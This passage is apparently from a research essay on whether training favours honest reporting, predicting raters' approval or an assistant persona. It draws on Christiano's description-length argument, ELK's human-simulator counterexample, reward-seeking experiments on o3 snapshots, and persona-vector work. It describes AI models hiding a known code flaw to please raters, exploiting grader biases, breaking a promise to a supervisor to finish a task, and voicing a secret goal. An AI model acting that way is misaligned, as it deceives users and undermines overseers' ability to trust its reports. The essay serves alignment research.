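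Two designs would fit the training data, and both contain the same world model. One adds a translation between the world model and natural language, so it can look up the facts a question is about and put them into words. The other adds only some knowledge of where the training data come from, which it uses to predict and output what the people writing the answers would write. If a question is about blackmail and the blackmailer has covered their tracks well enough to fool those people, the translating model reports the blackmail and the predicting model doesn't.

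Predicting the raters' answers adds little description length because the world model already contains most of what is needed. To predict footage of people, a model has to predict what people do, and writing answers into a dataset is one of those things. The only extra information needed is which event in the world counts as "the answer that goes into the training set". Answering honestly seems to need much more information, because something has to specify which states of the world model are covered by each word that might come up in a question, and few of those meanings follow from a general rule.

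Christiano supposes that the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, that predicting human answers takes 1,000 more, and that honest translation takes 10,000 more. Both totals include the N bits, so they differ by 9,000 bits, and the simplicity prior favours prediction by 2^9,000 to 1. Described from scratch, a person who answers questions would be far more complicated than a dictionary. Prediction adds only 1,000 bits in the example because N already includes almost all of that complexity.

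The 10,000-bit figure may be too high if honest answering can also reuse parts of the world model. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with Christiano, argues that a world model with people in it must already contain a lot of information about natural language. Honest answering could reuse this information, just as prediction reuses the model of people. The follow-up describes it as very plausible that this would recover all the extra bits.

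It also describes two cases in which that wouldn't happen. In the first, the world model represents people as collections of neurons, so it can predict what they will say without storing the meaning of any word in a form that another part of the network could use. In the second, the world model represents how people reason in language, including their mistakes, because it has to predict those too. The shortest way to reuse that representation is to copy it whole, and the copy would give the same wrong answers as the people. Even without these complications, recovering the bits would only produce a tie.

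### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano proposed changing the training procedure so that honest translation would save at least as much description length as it adds. A model that stores both a dictionary and a model of people stores the facts about language twice. A model that predicts the raters avoids this by storing the model of people and deriving their use of language from it. Christiano wanted a model to store the facts about language instead and derive part of its model of people from them.

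His proposed model has two heads, which are small output parts attached to one shared network. One head answers honestly and the other predicts human answers. The procedure specifies the model in two stages:

1. It specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 1,000 + 10,000 bits.
2. It fills in the other half, including the people, but accepts only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

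Without the agreement condition, the second stage would take N/2 bits and the total would be N + 11,000, which is worse than either simpler design. The condition saves bits by narrowing the choice. Naming one card out of 52 takes 5.7 bits, but only 2 if the card is already known to be an ace. Similarly, if a fraction f of all possible versions would meet the condition, specifying one of those takes log₂(1/f) fewer bits.

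Hardly any randomly specified people would speak English correctly. Christiano supposes that the fraction is 2^(−10,000), the same as the chance of getting a correct honest head by picking 10,000 bits at random. The second stage then costs N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the sum is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This description length equals that of the model that only predicts people. The equality depends on random dictionaries and random people being equally likely to give correct English. If random people were more likely to be correct than random dictionaries, the agreement condition would save fewer bits than it takes to specify the dictionary.

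The condition can save at most as many bits as it takes to specify the honest head, so it removes the handicap without giving honesty an advantage. To break the tie, Christiano adds a second way of labelling the data. In the simple process, one person looks at what happened and answers. In the complex process, people consult recordings, other witnesses and AI assistants, and so catch some of that person's errors. Suppose predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000. Training fits the main head to all the data, including cases where the simple process went wrong, but requires the two heads to agree only where the simple process went right.

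| Main head | Second head | Bits for the heads, less bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts the simple process | 11,000 − 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts the complex process | 12,000 − 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | 2,000 − 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the simple process | Any | Does not fit the data | – |

The cheapest pair that fits now has an honest main head, and it leads by 1,000 bits.

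Christiano calls the assumptions behind this result "somewhat-heroic". The complex process has to agree with the honest answer throughout the data, and predicting it has to take more bits than predicting the simple process. He thinks the second condition is most likely to hold if the AI assistants are as large as the model in training, because a model can't easily simulate something its own size. But the model might find a shortcut, such as working out where the assistants' discussion would end without simulating each step. The questions on which the heads must agree also have to be rich enough to determine all 10,000 bits of correct language use. Finally, the two labelling processes have to agree with each other with a probability of at least 2^(−1,000) over random world models. Otherwise a model that only predicts people, with one head for each process, could save enough bits from the agreement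 condition to be selected.

The follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, describes ways to cheat even before the second labelling process is introduced. The agreement condition saves bits because the procedure can discard unsuitable versions without using any bits, and a dishonest model can save bits the same way. It might, for example, require its world model to be logically consistent. An honest model can add that requirement too, but if consistency already settles some facts about language, the agreement condition saves fewer bits and no longer offsets the length of the whole dictionary.

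Another version of the proposal tests agreement on every possible input, except where a person couldn't understand the question. A world model whose people understand nothing would then pass automatically. Such people are very simple to describe, so the test excludes too little to save the necessary bits. According to the follow-up, this is basically fatal to that version. Christiano thought the specifics of his proposal were unlikely to hold up. The case for a tie between honesty and prediction depends more on reusing the language knowledge in the world model than on the two heads.

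### The human simulator and the direct translator

Later in 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu made the opposite first guess about the same problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose among the forecasts. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond. To tell these apart, developers train another network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

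The reporter could be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's state into human concepts. For example, the predictor might track what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator would find the points the diamond occupies and check which of the person's categories they fall under. Or the reporter could be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the forecast footage would believe. Both give correct answers throughout training. But when someone has tampered with the camera and left no visible sign, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

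Christiano and colleagues first suggest that the direct translator would be simpler than a human simulator. The translator has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain the concepts, all the relationships between them and a way to draw conclusions. If so, developers could favour honesty by penalising complexity. Training a separate reporter for a single question would increase the translator's advantage, because it would need only the few concepts in that question, while the simulator would still need most of its model of the person.

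They then argue that the advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. The size of the simulator depends on how people understand the world, which stays the same. The size of the translator depends on how much the predictor's representation of the world differs from theirs, and this difference has no obvious upper limit. For instance, to count the people in a room, a translator might have to work from rigid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, and each layer makes the conversion longer.

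An appendix gives an example of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in those totals in terms of objects that behave in typical ways, such as moving diagonally. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter when the objects are large enough.

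The proportional growth holds only for patterns that don't compress. A large object built from a small repeated part could have a short description that the translator could use. So the example shows that a crossover is possible but not that it is inevitable. That is enough for Christiano and colleagues, because they reject a training method if it would fail in any plausible world, however unlikely. They also say that their physics example isn't particularly realistic. The counterexample is therefore weaker evidence about what training will probably do than about whether a method is guaranteed to work.

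### Whether the human model is already paid for

Under the 1,000-bit estimate, predicting people adds little description length at any level of capability, while under the later argument it adds a lot until the predictor is large. The two differ because in the earlier example the world model already contains a model of people, which the predictor only has to locate, whereas in the vault example the reporter has to build its own.

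In an invented example, honest translation takes 500 bits, plus 5,000 bits for each layer between the predictor's concepts and human ones. A human model takes 40,000 bits to build, and using it to answer questions takes another 1,000.

| Layers between the predictor's concepts and human ones | Honest translation | Simulation with a new human model | Simulation reusing the world model's people |
|---|---|---|---|
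| 0 | 500 | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,500 | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 40,500 | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 45,500 | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 100,500 | 41,000 | 1,000 |

If the simulator has to build its own human model, honest translation has the shorter description up to eight layers and the longer one from nine onwards. If the simulator can reuse the people in the world model, its description is shorter whenever the two sets of concepts are appreciably far apart. At two layers, the target that the simplicity prior favours depends only on whether the simulator can reuse those people.

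In another appendix, Christiano and colleagues say they expect that if developers train the predictor and the reporter together, the reporter will almost inevitably reuse what the predictor has learned about people. They set this possibility aside because blocking the reuse wouldn't solve the problem. The reporter could still build its own model of a human, and if the predictor were large enough, that model would be shorter than honest translation.

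The right-hand column applies to a chat assistant, because the assistant learned a detailed model of people in pre-training. The initial argument that honesty is simpler because simulating a person is complex therefore gives little reassurance about assistants. It would apply better to a system trained only on data such as weather measurements or particle tracks. Training could still favour honesty in a language model if the model's concepts are close to ours.

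### Penalising computation time

Developers could penalise computation time as well as description length, since a short program can still be slow. Simulating a person looks slow, because the human simulator has to work through everything the person would take into account when answering a single question. The direct translator can instead look up a conclusion that the predictor has already computed. As the predictor does more of the reasoning, reusing its conclusions could save more time.

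The counterexample again uses a very large predictor. If its representation of the world has 10^13 parts, a simple question about the diamond may involve so many that looking them up takes longer than a person's reasoning would. The simulator only has to reason well enough to answer the training questions. Simulating human reasoning perfectly could take far longer than the lookup, because some inferences are practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the training questions may not include anything so hard. A question that is too hard for the simulator may also be too hard for the translator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less damaging than their others, and leave open the possibility that a cleverly chosen dataset could make honesty the faster option.

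"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to work out where the diamond is before it can forecast the footage, so an honest reporter could stop early. But sometimes what people will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could learn to report that the diamond is safe at that point, before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

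In early 2022 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won a prize. Several of the counterexamples to these proposals depend on human simulation being much simpler and faster than translation. One family of proposals would reward a reporter for giving different answers about situations that look identical on camera, since a plain human simulator would give the same answer to both. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would vary without being any more accurate. This would make the simulator slightly more complex and slower, so the counterexample works only if the plain simulator was much simpler and faster than honest translation.

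### When the model already uses human concepts

A natural reply to Christiano is that translation should take few bits for models trained on human text. Such a model has to predict sentences about diamonds, overdrafts and race conditions, and concepts that match those words help it do so. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds converge on much the same concepts, would be another reason to expect few layers between the model's concepts and ours. In the invented table, such a model would be in the top row, where honest translation takes 500 bits and simulating people takes at least 1,000.

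The banking example fits this reply. The model can name the flaw in a separate conversation, so it doesn't have to learn a new translation to report it. However complex that translation is, the model learned it in pre-training.

Christiano and colleagues accept that language models might do most of their thinking in human concepts that researchers haven't identified. They think it equally possible that some of the thinking is alien to people and has no short explanation, and that this will get worse as models overtake human abilities. They wrote this in 2021, about much weaker models. More capable models could diverge from human concepts, for example by finding regularities that nobody has named, or they could use the same concepts more accurately. The argument that translating a model's thinking into human concepts takes a longer description as capability grows works only if the model's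 concepts diverge from ours.

But the reply has another weakness, which applies even to today's models. A text predictor that names the flaw may be doing so because it predicts what a competent engineer would write. In that case, its ability to describe code in English and its ability to predict people are largely the same, and both are already in the world model. Shared concepts would then mean that both the honest answer and the rater's answer take few bits to specify. The remaining difference would be in the length of the pointer to each, and either pointer could be a few bits longer. That gap is much smaller than 9,000 bits, and Christiano's argument doesn't establish which pointer is shorter.

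### The problem without a translation cost

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a proof for the case where the AI's concepts need no translation, because they assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They represent training by a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts, decisions and scores, and whose arrows show what influences what.

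One of their examples closely resembles the banking case. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, D the AI's answer and E the judgment of an evaluator, who gives a score of 1 when the AI's answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. In training the code is simple enough for the evaluator to see whether it is correct. Later the AI has to judge code with subtle flaws, and Y becomes hidden from the evaluator. Two rules for answering are then possible:

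Honest: D = the most probable value of Y, given the AI's beliefs and what it observes

Evaluation simulator: D = the most probable value of Y, given what the evaluator observes

During training the two rules give the same answers and earn the same scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then any training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce the evaluation simulator. (If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, honest answers also score worse, which is a matter of fit.)

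The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It covers only training methods with no preference between honesty and simulation, which excludes methods with a simplicity prior or a penalty on computation time. It therefore doesn't show that honest training is impossible, or even that simulation is more likely. The choice depends on whatever else influences training, such as description length or the order of updates, and the theorem doesn't estimate either effect. It does show that even when a model shares every concept with the developers, correct ratings can leave the choice between honesty and simulation open.

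### Knowing what raters like and being aimed at it

Even if the ability to predict raters adds almost nothing to a model's description length, a model with that ability doesn't necessarily have approval as its target. That target also requires a pointer to the prediction. The size of this pointer is as uncertain as the size of a pointer to goodness, but experimenters can test whether it exists by changing what the model believes about the raters and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

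A 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective used this approach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and other researchers trained a model on invented documents about what reward models prefer, after which the model behaved accordingly. It also exploited biases that were described only in the documents and that it had never been trained to exploit.

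This matches the structure in Christiano's estimate. If a model had separately learned each habit that pleases raters, its description would grow with every habit, and reading about a new bias would not change its behavior. A model aimed at approval in general needs only one pointer, because its world model supplies the list of biases. The target's description can therefore stay short however many quirks the raters have. Because the researchers deliberately gave this model its objective, the audit shows how such a target would work but is not evidence of how likely ordinary training is to produce it.

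Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the target in models that nobody had built to have it. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped.

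It matters that the two authorities have conflicting preferences. A model that learns only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too and adopt it for the users' sake, which was a problem in the team's preliminary experiments. The documents also describe only what each authority prefers, never how an AI behaves, so the model can't simply imitate what it has read.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and can finish only by breaking that promise.

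| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both snapshots had processed documents about the same preferences, but the late one acted on them far more. If knowing what the grader wanted were enough, the documents should have had a large effect from the start. The late model might have absorbed the documents better, but the results of similar tests on harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, count against this. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on, but their choices changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership. Better absorption should have affected both comparisons. The trend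 was uneven, with a clear rise on some tasks and mixed evidence on others.

The team also tested the method on three models, each of which it had trained to please a different known authority. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. The one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of task, possibly because the model it was built from already did. The effect of training a model to cheat on tests varied widely between models. On one point of style, this training raised the shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

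These results concern automated graders and mostly coding tasks, so they are indirect evidence about models trained on human ratings. They also don't distinguish models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake from models that pursue it as a means to something else. The main difficulty for the simplicity argument is that the rise has at least two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the pointer to the grader because it was short. But following a grader that makes mistakes also earns a higher score than doing what the developers intended, which would strengthen the pointer regardless of its length.

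## Estimating the cost of an assistant persona

An assistant that hands over the banking code without mentioning the flaw may be writing the reply that a typical AI assistant would give, rather than predicting the rater. *The persona selection model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) makes the main case for expecting a persona target of this kind.

Predicting text requires modelling the people in it, so a network learns in pre-training to imitate a huge range of people, fictional characters and machines, which Marks and colleagues call personas. Post-training then draws out one of these personas, the Assistant, and refines it.

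Pre-training leaves the network with a probability distribution over the characters who might be speaking as the Assistant. Some are helpful, others rude or manipulative. Each post-training episode is evidence that updates this distribution. The result is still a distribution, so the user's words can narrow it further.

This account helps explain some odd experimental results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. Nothing about birds implies such answers, but a person who used those names would probably have lived then.

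### From a distribution to a number of bits

Marks and colleagues say that reusing the ability to model characters is a simple way to fit the post-training data. They don't count bits, and they don't compare personas with goodness or approval as targets. To restate their account as a claim about description length, we can give each character c the length

L(c) = −log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the probability, before post-training, that the network treats c as the one speaking. This resembles what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, where "simple" just means "probable". But the claim isn't circular here, because experimenters can estimate P(c) from the network's continuations before post-training begins, and the prediction can then fail.

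The restatement also needs SGD to favour characters in proportion to P(c). Marks and colleagues find the view that fine-tuning a network amounts to updating probabilities on evidence somewhat too strong. They rely more on fine-tuning's tendency to reuse existing machinery, which they compare to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different vertebrates. Machinery can be easy to reuse without having a short description. A commenter on *The persona selection model* draws a similar distinction between how easily gradient descent can reach a character and how common or simple that character is.

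Suppose the repertoire contains a million equally probable characters. Picking one takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits. In a real repertoire, common characters would take fewer bits and rare ones more, as with concepts.

Developers rarely want a stock character without changes. Specifying each additional trait takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of such characters who have it. The probabilities below are invented.

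| Description | Probability, given the rows above | Bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient technical consultant | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 |
| who checks finished work | 1 in 2 | 1 | 21 |
| who doesn't mind forgetting every conversation | 1 in 250 | 8 | 29 |
| who is comfortable with being switched off | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 39 |

A trait adds almost nothing to a persona's description length if it usually comes with the character, but a lot if it goes against type. Marks and colleagues cite comfort with being switched off and with having no lasting memory as traits that seldom appear in fiction. Other additions have no precedent in any character learned in pre-training, such as knowledge of the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools. A model aimed at goodness or approval would need that syntax too, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

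Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured something close to this cost in a finished assistant. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, whether it would say various statements that suit a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers in character. Their theory has the same form as the odds formula for two targets, with the persona's log odds equal to a negative starting value plus the evidence from the examples. The answers should change quickly around the point where this sum crosses zero. They could also change the starting value directly by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the theory's predictions correlated with the model's actual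 probabilities at 0.98.

The distance between two personas can be measured on a logarithmic scale, like a difference in description length. But in the experiment, each additional example counted for less than the one before, so the evidence didn't add up as it would from independent observations. The experiment also changed the prompt and the activations, whereas post-training changes the parameters.

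### How the assistant became a stock character

The first chatbots were built on language models trained on little text about such assistants. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues got a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) to act as an assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations at the start of its input. A later model can identify the same character from a much shorter description, the words "AI assistant".

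nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that the character began as a very incomplete sketch, which models partly filled in from what people said about language models. In a comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most of its noticeable qualities were either human choices from early on, perhaps thoughtless ones, or a model's guesses about things nobody had specified.

Later models were trained on much more text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied a blocklist of AI-related terms to a recent training corpus and flagged 9.3% of the data. The list also caught material about evil robots in science fiction and AI in general, so the share about chat assistants must be smaller. The team then trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. In two of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents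 about AIs behaving badly or well. The table shows how often each model, before post-training, chose the misaligned of two actions when told that it was an AI assistant.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Scenarios the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| As found, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

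The fall from 45% to 9% shifts the odds by about 3 bits. Much of this difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, which a simple role-model explanation wouldn't predict.

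By contrast, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned a persona's intended values from the start of pre-training differed clearly from ordinary models only after post-training. Before post-training, they scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a gap that could be chance. This fits the distinction between a concept's content and the pointer that makes it guide behaviour, since a model can learn what a character values without yet playing that character.

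All this text has shortened the description needed to specify the assistant, but it has also changed what that description specifies. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it.

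### Finding characters in the activations

If post-training selects a character that the network can already represent, researchers should be able to find the representation before post-training and use it to change behaviour afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one way of doing this in 2025, which they called persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as "evil", experimenters have a model answer questions under one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or lack the intended trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

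v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Adding a multiple of v while the model writes makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four such vectors in 17 snapshots from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They found usable vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the finished assistant. The directions changed during pre-training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. Steering towards evil reached full strength within about 12 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

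In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles ranging from editor and jester to ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, and the researchers averaged its activations over the replies that stayed in role to get a vector for the whole character. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors.

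The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other, with the default assistant almost at that end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. When told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still identified itself as a language model from Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant, it described being born in São Paulo.

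The team also applied the axis to two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified traits from the model's activations instead of choosing them in advance. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to get 2.1 million features from GPT-4o. They compared the model before and after narrow training on bad advice had made it broadly malicious, and selected 1,000 features that had become more active.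 They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour, both by causing it in the original model and by suppressing it in the retrained ones. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts such directions before the harmful training, to rule out that the training creates them, and compares them with random directions. But switching characters may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers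 whether harmful training also damages a network's ability to keep characters apart, and proposes testing this by preserving that ability during the training.

### What one direction leaves out

Choosing one of 2.1 million features takes 21 bits, about the same as choosing one of a million characters. Wang and colleagues have another reason to think the description is short. They also produced the broad misbehaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score for each answer but no example to copy. Since a score carries so little information, they suggest that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

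The 21 bits are like the setting of a light switch, which takes one bit to describe but lights the room only because of the wiring. Later parts of the network similarly have to turn a persona feature into a criminal scheme in one conversation and dangerous medical advice in another. If pre-training built this mechanism, it belongs to the world model and adds no description length, but anything that post-training built has to be counted.

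Early persona vectors still work in a finished assistant, so much of the internal structure they rely on must predate post-training. But the assistant axis gains its association with being an AI later, and Marks and colleagues cite work that found some features only in the post-trained model. In one study, these features often concerned refusals or false information and made up under 1% of the total, although even a fraction of a percent of a dictionary of millions is thousands of features.

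A single feature rarely captures a whole character. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce errors. None of the retrained models behaved exactly like the original model steered with one feature. If a character needed ten features, each with a 21-bit index and 4 bits for its strength, the description would take 250 bits and would still cover only what the features capture. Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to treat the assistant as a single direction, and suspect that part of the persona is in the parameters without showing up in the activations. They also didn't test frontier or reasoning models.

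### Three characters with the same short description

A character's position on the assistant axis doesn't determine its values. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel.

Several quite different characters could be called a helpful AI assistant. In the banking example, they would give different replies for different reasons.

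| Character | Reply about the hidden flaw | What might change the reply |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who cares about the customers | Reports it | Learning that the accounts hold only test money |
| An assistant who wants approval | Leaves it out | Learning that the rater now rewards warnings |
| A typical AI assistant with no settled values | Does whatever such assistants usually do in similar text | A different setting or wording |

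The engineer comes close to the goodness target and the approval-seeker to the approval target, so the persona target overlaps with both. A persona's short description doesn't favour any of the three characters. Suppose that "helpful assistant" takes 20 bits to describe, and that half of such characters care about doing right, a quarter want approval and a quarter have no settled values. The full descriptions then take 21, 22 and 22 bits. Because all three share the same 20 bits, only the remaining bits matter, and they favour the engineer by only 2 to 1 over either of the others. If more of the assistants in the training text sought approval, the order could reverse.

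The approval-seeker is a plausible candidate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits, including sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness, and found a usable vector for it early in pre-training. As for the character with no settled values, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable region in the space of character traits, and suggests that many characters a model can play don't qualify. Lu and colleagues describe assistants as only loosely tied to their default persona. Over many simulated conversations, the latest user message strongly predicted where the reply fell on the assistant axis, and the model tended to drift away from the assistant when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed it about its own nature.

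Even a model playing a conscientious engineer might leave out a flaw that such an engineer would be unlikely to notice, whereas a model aimed at goodness would use everything it knows. This difference could matter more the further the model's knowledge exceeds that of the people in its training text.

### How much a persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In one view they describe, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant, like an actor. In the opposite view, the network has no goals of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. They also discuss an intermediate view in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

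Their example is a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could play Alice, who knows what happened and lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob answers honestly, but the model as a whole deceives the user. A coding assistant could likewise switch to a programmer who has never heard of simultaneous transfers whenever a warning would lower its score. No character would seek approval, but the model's target would still be approval, and its description would have to include the switching rule as well as the characters.

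The behaviour Marks and colleagues report doesn't decide between these views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file, much as a base model would. But the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, a user offers a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such tests, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

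The interpretability evidence may also make the account look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find more of them.

In the comments, a critic objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left a model well-behaved, that too would have seemed to support the account. The critic wanted surprising predictions made in advance. One author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The author also argued that what matters is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common, however rare it was initially. The critic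 still thought the explanation relied on hindsight, but admitted that the bird-name result was harder to explain away. I think the demand for advance predictions is reasonable, especially because a description-length version of the account would need them to avoid circularity.

Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could weaken the account. Networks trained that way from scratch have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. It is unclear how much current language models learn from post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models apparently learned from scratch to solve hard chess puzzles. They had not found their account less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they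 think it plausible that the account will become much less useful.

Another commenter expects heavy training on long tasks to distort the Assistant gradually, for example by stretching what counts as honest, without replacing it with something else. One of the authors described the result as a descendant of the Assistant that resembles no character in the pre-training text, and the commenter agreed. Each distortion would add to the description length as another departure from the stock character. At 10 bits each, 100 departures would take 1,000 bits, fifty times as many as picking the character took.

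## Weighing a shorter description against a better fit to the ratings

An assistant that departs from its stock character in 100 ways takes longer to describe than the stock character, but it may also earn higher ratings. In the odds formula, the difference in description length is a fixed number of bits, while the difference in fit grows with every rating. So with enough ratings, a target that predicts them even slightly better than a shorter one will have better odds.

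### How many ratings cancel a lead of 9,000 bits

In Christiano's example, predicting people took 9,000 fewer bits than answering honestly. Suppose instead that the goodness target is 9,000 bits shorter than the approval target, because the network has to build a detailed model of its raters before it can aim at their approval.

Each label records which of two replies a rater preferred. On 95% of labels the rater picks the better reply. On the other 5% the rater makes a predictable mistake, such as marking down a warning about a flaw that the tests don't catch. The approval target includes a model of these mistakes, so it predicts every label with certainty. The goodness target contains no information about which labels will be wrong, so the best it can do is give the better reply a probability of 95% every time. This costs log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, when the rater is right and log₂(1/0.05),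 or 4.32 bits, when the rater is wrong. The average cost is the binary entropy of the error rate e, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no event is:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

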